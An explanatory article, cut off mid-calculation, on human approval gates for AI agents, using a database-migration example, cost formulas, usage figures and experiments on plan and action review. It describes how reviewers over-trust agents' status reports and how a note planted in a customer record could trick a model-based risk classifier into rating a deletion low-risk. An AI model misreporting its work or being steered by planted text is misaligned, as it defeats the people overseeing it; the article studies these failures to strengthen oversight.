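# Human approval of AI agents' plans and actions: time cost, errors caught and misplaced trust

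## What an approval gate is and what it is meant to do

An approval gate is a point at which an AI system must wait for a person's consent before it continues. Developers build these gates into AI agents, which are systems that connect a language model to software tools so that the model can run commands, edit files, fill in web forms and send payments as well as write text. The person at the gate, called the reviewer, can approve, change or reject what the agent proposes. Developers of coding agents have recently begun to give part of this job to automated reviewers, which are models that approve or block actions in a person's place.

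The case for approval gates is that agents can act outside the conversation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a conversation often stays on the screen as text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or make an unintended transfer. An action that may look trivial, such as a single click, can confirm a destructive operation.

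A gate is one form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also hold that a person can intervene only with both the control to change what happens and the understanding to see when a change is necessary. A gate gives the reviewer control, because the agent stops until somebody answers, but it doesn't give her understanding. Very often she gets that from the agent, which tells her how likely its plan is to work and what it has already done.

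### An example: moving the customer records

A small company wants to move its 4,000 customer records from an old database to a new one and gives the job to an agent. The agent draws up six steps:

1. List every table and field in the old database.
2. Set up matching tables in the new one.
3. Copy the records.
4. Compare the copy with the original.
5. Connect the company's website and billing software to the new database.
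6. Delete the old copy.

The first five steps leave the original records unchanged, so anyone who finds a mistake can go back to them. This is somewhat inconvenient after step five, because new orders will by then have gone into the new database. Nobody can undo step six, because the company has no other backup.

Each cycle begins when the agent sends its six-step proposal to the reviewer, here the office manager. The agent includes a feasibility estimate, which is its stated probability that the plan will succeed, say 90 percent. An estimate may instead cover a single step. If each of the six steps has a 97 percent chance of success and the steps fail independently, the chance that all six succeed is only about 83 percent (0.97^6). The manager then approves the plan, edits it or rejects it. If she approves it, the agent carries out the steps and writes a status report, its own account of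 what it did and whether it worked. The report might say that it copied all 4,000 records without errors.

That report is also the manager's main reason for saying yes when the agent asks for permission to delete the old copy. If the agent was wrong to report that the copying and the comparison went well, she can follow the procedure faithfully and still lose the records.

In software, the workflow literally waits for approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes one version. The workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the decision to the reviewer and, once she answers, returns the token with a message of success or failure. The guidance says the reviewer should see the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data it relied on and the likely consequences, with the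 deciding facts displayed prominently. It warns that review is a formality if she sees only the proposed action. The manager's approval box should therefore show not only "Delete old database?" but also the record counts on both sides, the result of the comparison and the fact that no backup exists.

### Approving a plan, an action or a result

With plan approval, the manager could consent once to a whole sequence of steps before any work starts. With action approval, she could consent to one step just before it runs. She could also let the agent finish and then check the result, which involves no gate.

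*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that lets the user check an agent's work before, during and after a task in one interface. The user sees the agent's plan as a list of plain sentences, can rewrite any of them, and must accept the plan before the agent does anything. During the work, the agent requests approval for high-stakes actions. At the end, the user can review the actions behind each step or ask the agent about its answer.

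They argue for starting with the plan mainly because an agent may work for minutes or hours, and a misunderstanding is much easier to clear up before that work than after it. People also know things the agent does not. The office manager may know that the accountant's spreadsheets still read from the old database, so even a competent migration would break the monthly accounts. She can then add a step to the plan.

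But a plan only describes what the agent will do. Mozannar and colleagues chose plain sentences over, for instance, a short program because users find sentences easier to follow, and they accept some loss of flexibility in exchange. The manager therefore approves the words "delete the old copy", and the agent later runs a command that may name the wrong database. Plan approval cannot catch this error because the command did not exist when she approved the plan. The results of steps one to five were not known then either. Action approval at step six shows her the command itself, when the evidence about the copy is available. It also interrupts her again, and by then it is late to discover that the whole approach was wrong.

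A check of the finished result can reveal that 130 customers have lost their phone numbers, but after step six the reviewer can do little about it. The same check is far more useful at a checkpoint, a point during the task when the reviewer inspects the work so far. The natural place for one is between steps four and five, while the old database is still in use and intact.

### Consent or veto

Engineers studied these arrangements long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote vehicles that search the seabed and handle objects. It introduced a ten-level scale of automation that researchers still use. At the lowest level, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to do the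 job, does it, and decides whether to tell anyone.

Two middle levels matter most for approval gates. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action, tells the person in time for her to stop it, and carries it out unless she does. In principle, the person makes the final decision at both levels.

If nobody answers, the consent rule blocks the action, while the veto rule lets it go ahead. Suppose the agent reaches step six at half past five on a Friday and the manager has gone home. Under the consent rule, the agent waits all weekend and the old database is still there on Monday. Under a veto rule with an hour's notice, the agent has deleted it by seven that evening. Only the consent rule makes an approval gate in the strict sense. AWS recommends a matching default for requests that time out, which is to pass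 them to somebody else or fall back on a safe action, typically blocking the operation. A veto rule still saves a good deal of waiting on steps that are easy to reverse, and the company might reasonably use it for steps one and two.

So a level on the scale describes a step better than it describes an agent. Shneiderman (2020) objects more broadly that a single scale from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in one look like a loss of the other. He proposes treating them as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. The database example fits his proposal fairly well, because the agent can do all the typing while the manager keeps full authority over the deletion. Shneiderman also cites Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

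Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy for present-day agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver is close to the reviewer at a gate, because the agent works alone and turns to the person only in specified situations that need approval. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require even a very capable agent to ask before every action. A more capable agent is therefore not in itself a reason to remove the gate, although it changes how many bad actions there are to catch.

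### The four outcomes of a decision

The action in front of the reviewer is either good or bad, and she either approves it or rejects it.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Good action** | The work goes on as it should | False rejection: delay and rework for nothing |
| **Bad action** | The harm goes through | The gate has done its job |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer stops, and the false-rejection rate is the share of good actions that the reviewer stops. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses the terms "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate" for these measures.

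Neither rate means much alone. In a hypothetical year, the company's agent sends 200 requests, ten of them bad. A manager who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 190 times, or 95 percent of the time, but catches none of the bad requests. A manager who rejects everything catches all ten but makes the agent useless. A third manager reads each request, stops eight of the ten bad ones and wrongly rejects 19 of the 190 good ones. Her catch rate is 80 percent and her false-rejection rate is 10 percent. She makes the right decision 179 times, or 89.5 percent of the time, so her accuracy is lower than that of the manager who approves everything.

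Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for decisions of this kind, separates sensitivity from response bias, both of which affect a catch rate. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes sensitivity as the ability to tell a target from noise and response bias as the readiness to answer one way or the other. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity, written d′, equals z(catch rate) − z(false-rejection rate), where z converts a rate into a distance on the bell curve. For the third manager, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

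Suppose a scare makes her stricter but no better at telling good requests from bad. To stop 95 percent of the bad ones, she must now reject about 32 percent of the good ones, which raises the number of needless refusals from 19 to 60 a year. Someone who looked only at the catch rate would think she had improved.

Whether the stricter policy is worth having depends on what each mistake costs, and this is also where speed comes in. The average cost of a request is roughly

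*b*(1 − *H*)*L* + (1 − *b*)*F* × *R* + *T*

where *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *H* the catch rate, *F* the false-rejection rate, *L* the loss from a bad action that gets through, *R* the cost of a needless rejection and *T* the cost of the reviewer's time and the agent's wait. Put *R* at $20 and *T* at $1. With no gate the company loses 0.05*L* per request. With the manager in her ordinary mood it loses 0.01*L* + $2.90, so the gate pays for itself once a bad action costs more than about $73. Her stricter policy beats her ordinary one only when a bad action costs more than about $550. Deleting the only copy of the customer records is well above that line and renaming a column is probably well below it, which is a reason to treat them differently.

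A manager who spends ten seconds on each request instead of two minutes lowers *T* and very likely lowers her sensitivity too, although the formula treats the two as separate. A report that a gate has become faster is therefore hard to interpret without both error rates.

### Trusting the agent too much, and estimates that deserve trust

Over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) warns that people may rely so heavily on automated output that they fail to notice errors or unfairness in it. The manager over-relies on the agent if the copy is missing 130 records and she approves the deletion because the agent reported that the copy was complete.

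One cause of this is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than evidence that contradicts it. The manager shows automation bias if she has a customer list open that reveals the gap but approves anyway because the agent reported no errors. If she had no time to look, or nothing to look at, she still over-relied on the agent, but the cause is different and the remedy probably is too. Making people more suspicious can lead them to do everything themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the trade-off between this and automation bias as a main concern of the older research on automation.

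How far the manager should trust the agent's feasibility estimates depends on their calibration and discrimination. Estimates are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so about nine in ten of the plans that the agent gives a 90 percent chance should succeed. Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the attempts that succeed from those that fail.

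An agent can have calibration without discrimination, and vice versa. If 80 percent of its database migrations succeed and it attaches "80 percent" to every plan, it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so a manager could not use the number to decide which plan to read closely. If it instead gives 99 percent to every plan that succeeds and 95 percent to every plan that fails, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor, because plans rated at 95 percent never work. A manager with a record of past results could still learn to stop every plan rated below 99 percent.

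## Choosing what needs approval: the plan, single actions, or only exceptions

An agent that moves a database may run hundreds of commands, and the office manager cannot usefully read each one, so somebody has to decide beforehand which ones need her approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a series of tests in a fixed order. The software first checks the proposed action against a list of forbidden actions and blocks any match. It then checks a list of permitted actions and runs any match without asking. Anything on neither list goes to a person. The order matters because the lists can overlap. If one rule permits all commands on the old database and another forbids deleting the customer table, the software blocks the deletion.

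Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a wrong action would do. They offer this as a design pattern and did not test how many errors it prevents.

### Sorting the six steps

Here is one way to apply the procedure to the customer records.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | Damage if it goes wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the tables and fields | Nothing to undo | Very little | Allow |
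| 2. Set up the new tables | Yes | Very little | Allow, in the new database only |
| 3. Copy the records | Yes, if they stay inside the company | Small, unless they leave it | Allow to the new database, forbid any other destination |
| 4. Compare copy and original | Nothing to undo | None directly, but a false match would mislead the manager at step six | Allow, and show her the result |
| 5. Connect the website and billing | With some trouble | Lost orders, wrong invoices | Ask |
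| 6. Delete the old copy | No | Loss of customer records | Ask, under stricter conditions |

AWS would be stricter about steps two and three. Its baseline lets an agent read data freely but requires one reviewer to approve even low-risk changes. Financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, such as a second reviewer or confirmation through a separate channel. In a small company, the manager's approval of the plan could reasonably cover steps two and three, as long as the software confines the agent to the new database. The owner might have to confirm step six as well.

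The table depends on circumstances that the company can change. Step six is irreversible only because there is no other backup. If the manager first saved a copy on a disk that the agent cannot reach, a mistaken deletion would take an afternoon to fix, and the copy would probably protect the records better than even the most careful approval. The agent can undo the copying in step three by emptying the new tables, but nobody can undo sending 4,000 people's details to a stranger, so a rule that simply permits "copying" is too loose.

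Reversibility and damage also don't measure how likely an action is to be wrong. In the earlier cost example, 5 percent of requests were bad, and requiring approval saved money if a bad action cost more than about $73. If only one request in a thousand is bad and everything else stays the same, that threshold rises to about $3,750. A company that keeps records of its agent's mistakes should use them when deciding which actions need approval.

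The software that sorts requests must also be hard to manipulate. Suppose a customer has typed into the notes field of their record that an administrator has already cleared all deletions. A language model that reads the note while classifying a deletion request could rate the request as low-risk because of it. AWS therefore wants fixed rules to make the final decision, using a model's assessment only as an optional input that the rules check again. The rules can also consider circumstances such as the time of day and how often similar requests have arrived. They should probably require approval for forty deletions in a minute at three in the morning, even if they would not for a single deletion on a weekday.

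How finely to sort actions is a harder question. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones require someone to maintain a rulebook. Fine sorting may also confuse people. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarize experiments in which people assigned new tasks to several simulated drones and then rerouted the drones accordingly. Each job ran at a low or high level of automation, and people finished both jobs faster when the levels matched than when they differed. A follow-up with a heavier workload again favored matching levels and gave further evidence that operators sometimes act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do.

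The manager could easily make the same kind of mistake. If the agent asks her about step two but not step three, she may assume it would have asked about step three if anything had looked odd. A rule she can remember, such as "it asks before it touches anything that customers or the accountant use", might serve her better than a more exact one.

### Standing permissions

In practice, users write much of the permitted list themselves, often by clicking a button that tells the agent not to ask again. AWS accepts these standing permissions for routine operations but points out that people then exercise their judgment when they grant the permission instead of when the agent acts. It recommends limiting each permission to a specific command, form of input or resource, and advises against any that covers all future operations of a given type. It also recommends that riskier operations be ineligible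 or need confirming again at intervals, and that somebody be able to inspect and withdraw every permission.

Many users of coding agents do roughly the opposite. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of the company's coding agent had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so a rule that permits "python" also permits a Python program that deletes every file it can access.

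Anthropic does not say what group the 5 and 43 percent are shares of. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent practically unlimited permission, but if they are shares of the people who wrote rules, about half did. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some time switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

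Anthropic published these figures while announcing that an automated reviewer would replace most permission requests, so it had a reason to make the requests look bad. But the figures mostly describe settings and clicks, which a company can count fairly reliably. They suggest that careful rules about which actions need approval may not last a month in use. An approval box that offers to remember "this comparison script, on these two databases" lets the manager grant a narrower permission than one that offers to remember "python".

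### An experiment with plans and actions

Sorting determines which actions reach a person. It leaves open whether she should also approve the plan, and how much her involvement will help at either stage. He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested involvement at both stages in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They analyzed the work of 248 people recruited online, who each did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as booking a flight.

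About half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others could not change it. About half of each group also took part in the execution. They could let a proposed action proceed, send feedback so that the agent proposed another, or specify the action themselves. For everyone else, the agent carried out the plan alone. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result. They had more power than a reviewer who can only approve or reject, so the results probably show the most that such a reviewer could achieve.

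The researchers chose three errands where the agent's first plan was flawed and three where it was sound. The table gives the share of errands that ended correctly.

| Errand | First plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card payment | Flawed | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
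| 3. Television repair | Flawed | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Alarms | Sound | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Return flight | Sound | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | Sound | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Involvement made no reliable difference to average performance, although it had been predicted to improve it. The results for individual errands are more informative.

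In the currency errand, the agent's plan put both exchanges under one main step. Because the agent produced only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, and 10 to 13 percent of those groups got the correct result. None of the participants involved only in the execution got it. They could correct an action the agent proposed, but they could not add a missing step.

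For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request when carrying it out. Editing the plan beforehand could not help much with that error. User involvement in the execution raised the success rate, but only from 6 to 23 percent.

So a reviewer checking either the plan or the actions could do little about errors in the other, as with the accountant's spreadsheets and the wrongly named database. He and his colleagues also looked at 717 cases in which the plan had earned the top score, and the agent still got 235 of them wrong. In 49 percent of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail.

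User involvement can make a good plan worse, as it did in the alarm errand. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday, except on Thursday, when it should move to eight in the evening. The agent's plan already scored five out of five, so edits could not raise its score. In the group that only edited plans, average plan quality fell to 4.3 and the success rate fell from 95 to 75 percent. In the group that also took part in the execution, quality fell only to 4.8. Both groups had the same editing tools, so some of the difference between them may be chance, and the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. But sound plans also lost quality in the other two errands.

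Newer agents presumably write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did. If so, a larger share of reviewers' edits will be to plans that needed no changes, and the alarm errand may be a better guide than the currency errand to how people use agents today. The remaining flaws may be more serious, though.

### Why involvement did not improve trust

He and colleagues expected people who edited plans to judge them more critically, as programmers do when they look for bugs. For every errand, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted any other plan. In all four groups, about half of the answers were calibrated. Someone who trusted every plan would have done as well, because three of the six plans had the top score.

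The two groups that could not edit are easier to compare because everyone in them judged the same plans. On average, about 13 percent of people distrusted the flawed plans, and about the same share distrusted the sound ones. Their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they told flawed plans from sound ones, was therefore roughly zero.

The scoring is somewhat unfair to participants on the credit card errand. The plan counted as flawed, but it led to the correct result in 78 percent of the runs without user involvement, so participants had some reason to trust it. Trust was misplaced on the currency errand, where the unedited plan never produced a correct result, yet between 80 and 89 percent of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

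He and colleagues suspect that the plans were too plausible. They were well organized and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant found the planning hard and mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine". This explanation is reasonable but untested, because the experiment did not compare plausible plans with clumsy ones.

There is probably another cause. A plan to conduct foreign exchange transactions that then lists a purchase and a sale would make sense to a human clerk. It fails only because of how this agent turns steps into actions. The tutorial explained that rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to every plan. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step of the plan. The manager would then see a draft of the deletion command, including the database's name, before any work began. She would still need to check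 the final command, because the agent might change it by then.

People who worked on the plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and were less confident about the plans. Their lower confidence did not help them tell good plans from bad. Participants with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but it does not support the idea that familiarity alone corrects misplaced trust.

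He et al. conclude that involving people in execution brings more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. That conclusion deserves less weight than they give it, because involving people in execution produced a statistically significant gain in correct results on only one errand, the trip to Japan.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for permission to act, according to Anthropic's usage figures. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely and approve many commands by reflex. The difference may be a reason to ask for approval of plans rather than single actions.

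The two percentages cannot establish that. In the notation used earlier, the share of requests that a reviewer rejects is

*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*

or the bad requests she catches plus the good ones she stops by mistake. Imagine a user who reads plans and commands with equal care, stopping 80 percent of the bad ones and 1 percent of the good ones. She will reject 3 percent of commands if about 2.5 percent of them are bad, and 39 percent of plans if about 48 percent of them need changing. Nothing about her attention differs between the two.

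Plans plausibly need changing far more often than single commands. A plan depends on how the agent interprets a request that may be vague, while many commands only read a file or run a test. Users may also ask for plans mainly when the work is difficult. And they can reject a plan just to add a detail or because they changed their minds, even if the agent made no error.

Standing permissions also make the 3 percent figure harder to interpret, because once a user has permitted a type of command, requests of that type are no longer counted. If people mostly exempt routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which makes a 97 percent approval rate look more worrying. But the users who care least about permissions may have stopped receiving requests, in which case the rate would barely reflect their behavior.

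The rejection rate depends on both how closely people check requests and how many requests are bad. To separate the two, researchers have to plant requests known to be bad and measure how often people stop them. Anthropic did this for dangerous commands. For plans, the closest evidence here is the experiment by He and colleagues, in which people distrusted flawed plans no more often than sound ones. Their participants were doing invented errands for a small payment, while a developer reading a plan for her own software knows more and has more to lose. She may well do better, but the rejection rate is not evidence that she does.

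### Asking first, allowing a veto, or watching

The manager must also choose whether an agent waits for her approval or acts unless she vetoes it. Researchers who study aircraft and drones call the first rule management by consent and the second management by exception. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* found a strong preference for consent, and the pilots most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted toward exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. About 78 percent of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at least once.

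Pilots can miss problems even when automation needs their consent to act. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while receiving instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction itself had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried out a reasonable instruction in an inappropriate way. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure.

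The pilots did particularly badly with conflicts in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback from the system and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next. The manager faces a similar difficulty if a command that deletes the old database also deletes the log files stored beside it. She would have to spot an effect she had no reason to look for. An approval box that lists everything the command will change gives her a better chance of noticing it than one that repeats the command's purpose.

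Direct comparisons of consent and exception have had mixed results. *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared the two, along with manual control, for supervising several simulated drones. According to Cummings and Mitchell's review of this work in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, consent gave the best performance and awareness of the situation in one study, but a later study by the same group found no difference.

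Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defenses. At the highest level of automation, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within a window of up to 30 seconds. Operators at this level showed signs of automation bias, which is a reason for caution about vetoes. But the other levels offered information or advice, and none had a consent rule, so the result is not evidence that requiring consent would have worked better. The sample was also very small.

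These experiments are old, and supervising drones is very different from reading a proposed database command. But they show that a reviewer who cannot recognize a bad action will let it through under either rule. The consent rule mainly protects against the reviewer being absent or slow.

Users of coding agents can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. McCain, Millar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that they have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. It does not show that they stop more harmful actions, because an agent that runs for longer gives its user more occasions to interrupt, and an interruption may only add a detail the user forgot to mention.

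The same study found that the agent stops to ask for input more often as tasks become more complex. This could reduce how much the user needs to watch the agent, but only if it recognizes when it is likely to be wrong.

Interruption works best when an error develops slowly enough for someone to see it. During step three, the manager might notice that the first few hundred copied records have no phone numbers. She can stop the agent, have it empty the new table and start again, losing only some time. The deletion in step six may finish in a second, before she can notice a problem and stop it, so the agent has to ask her first.

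## Choosing how often to stop: what checks cost and save in time

The deletion has to wait for the manager's answer, however long that takes. For steps that the agent can repeat, she can choose how often to check. That choice is mostly a tradeoff between the time each check takes and the time lost when she finds a mistake after the agent has built further steps on it.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the agent sets up the new customer table without a field for phone numbers in step two, and then copies the records into it in step three. The manager and the agent can lose time in five ways:

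- She reads the request and looks at the evidence.
- The agent waits until she answers.
- She has to find her place again in the payroll she was doing when the request arrived.
- Once she notices that the phone numbers are missing, she searches the agent's steps for the cause.
- The agent repeats the faulty step and everything after it.

Checking more often adds reading, waiting and interruption, but it shortens the search for a mistake and leaves fewer steps to repeat. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for coding agents, where a question interrupts the developer but an agent that continues on a wrong assumption creates work to fix later.

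Most measurements of reading time concern code, not approval requests. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers using Copilot, a coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Their own survey of 203 developers suggests that checking is also tiring. Half of the respondents said agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Thirty-eight percent work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves.

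An agent can wait far longer for a person to respond than the person spends reading. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4,265 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The median wait for the developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of the waits lasted longer than 20.6 minutes. Even with each pause capped at an hour, waiting for the developer made up 64 percent of session time. These waits include the time the developer took to read a result, think and type, so they are not approval times, since an approval may take one click. But they show how often the person is busy with something else.

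There is less evidence about approvals themselves. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues compared the time from each tool call to its result with the tool's running time. The difference was 0.13 seconds at the median but reached 10 seconds in the slowest 1 percent of calls. They suspect that approvals account for the slow cases but did not test this, and the difference also includes startup and scheduling delays. Automated approval also adds delay. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that the protective steps around one automated decision, such as saving a snapshot so the command can be undone, took about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

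A long wait can also cost money. Model providers keep a recent conversation in temporary storage and charge about a tenth of the normal price to read it back, but they discard it after a long enough pause. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Claude Opus, a typical history of 126,000 tokens (word fragments) costs about 6 cents to read from storage and at least 63 cents to process again.

The delay an approval request causes probably depends more on whether anyone is there to answer than on how long the request is. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls an agent's work "watched" when a person is there to answer questions and "unwatched" otherwise. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, described an unwatched job that he started at 10 p.m. and that ran until 5 a.m. An approval request at 10:15 p.m. could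 have held it up for most of the night.

While a request waits for approval, the agent can work on other tasks, provided they don't depend on the answer. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that does this by saving the details of the proposed action and resuming it once somebody approves it. The customer records may change during the wait, so the agent should repeat its comparison before it deletes anything.

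Measurements of how long people take to return to their own work after an approval request are hard to find. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that engineers who run several agents at once have to switch between the agents' requests, but doesn't say how long switching takes. This time could greatly change the earlier cost example, which put the reviewer's time and the agent's wait at $1 per request, or two minutes' pay for a manager who earns $30 an hour. If she needs another five minutes to get back into the payroll, the cost rises to $3.50, and a bad action must cost about $135 instead of $73 for the gate to pay for itself.

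### Why long tasks usually contain an error

The argument for checking before the end uses the same multiplication that gave 83 percent for the six-step plan. If each of ten steps succeeds independently 95 percent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That chance rises to about 90 percent if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and falls to about 35 percent if each step succeeds 90 percent of the time.

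Treating the steps as independent is a strong assumption. An agent that misunderstands the request may get several steps wrong for the same reason, so the failures cluster in fewer runs and the chance of a fully correct run is higher than the product of the steps' success rates. If the ten steps always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 95 percent.

How early an error occurs also matters. In the independent case, 40 percent of runs contain at least one error, and in about 56 percent of those runs the first error falls in the first five steps. At least half of the run's steps then come after the mistake, and a reviewer who looks only at the end finds it after the agent has carried them all out.

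### How people look for an error

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) wanted to calculate the best moments for a check. They first studied how people supervise agents. Eight participants each did five tasks with existing agents: booking travel, filling a shopping cart, putting invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game *Overcooked*. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others.

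Participants tended to follow the same cycle. They checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. They checked the result in all 40 trials, looked for the error in 35 and gave a correction in 33. The most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it carried out. In the travel task, the list gave July 4 as the chosen start date, while the screenshot showed July 9.

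Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Being able to interrupt did not solve the problem for most of them, because six said they were still unsure when to look. People gain little from automation if they have to watch it constantly to pick the right moment.

### The expected-time formula

From this cycle, Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints so as to minimize the expected time to a correct result. In slightly shortened notation, its central formula is

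*E*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *B*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*d*(*m*) + *f* + *r*(*m*) + *B*(*m* − 1)]

The symbols mean the following:

- *i* is the last step that the reviewer has confirmed, and *j* is the step after which she will check next.
- *E*(*i*, *j*) is the expected time from step *i* to the end of the task.
- *c* is the time she needs to confirm whether the result after step *j* is right.
- *P* is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is correct, which is the product of their success probabilities.
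- *B*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* to the end if all later checks come at the best points.
- *m* is the first wrong step. The sign Σ adds up the terms for every possible *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*.
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that the steps before *m* succeed and step *m* fails.
- *d*(*m*) is the time she needs to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one.
- *f* is the time she needs to explain the correction.
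- *r*(*m*) is the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- *B*(*m* − 1) is the expected time from the last correct step to the end.

So she always spends time on the confirmation. If the result is right, the task continues from step *j*. If it is wrong, the search, the correction and the repeated steps take additional time, and the task continues from just before the error. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to run each step once, which is the same for every schedule.

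The program works backward from the point where the last step has passed its check and the remaining time is zero. It first calculates the best schedule for someone who has confirmed everything except the last step, then everything except the last two, and so on back to the start. At each point it tries every possible place for the next check and keeps the one with the lowest expected time. It leaves out the correction time *f*, which does not affect the choice of schedule because the reviewer has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

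### Two steps by hand

In an example task with two steps, each step has a 0.8 probability of success. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take 1 unit of time.

Start with the case where the reviewer has already confirmed step one. She spends 1 unit confirming step two. With probability 0.2 it is wrong, and she spends 1 on inspection and 1 on the repeat before she is back where she started:

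*B*(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *B*(1)) = 1.4 + 0.2 × *B*(1)

Moving the last term to the left gives 0.8 × *B*(1) = 1.4, so *B*(1) = 1.75.

Now let *x* be the expected time for the whole task if she checks after each step. After confirming step one, she continues to step two with probability 0.8 and repeats step one with probability 0.2:

*x* = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *x*) = 2.8 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 3.5

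Let *y* be the expected time if she checks only at the end. With probability 0.2, step one was wrong, which means one inspection and two repeated steps. With probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, step one was right and step two wrong, which means two inspections and one repeated step:

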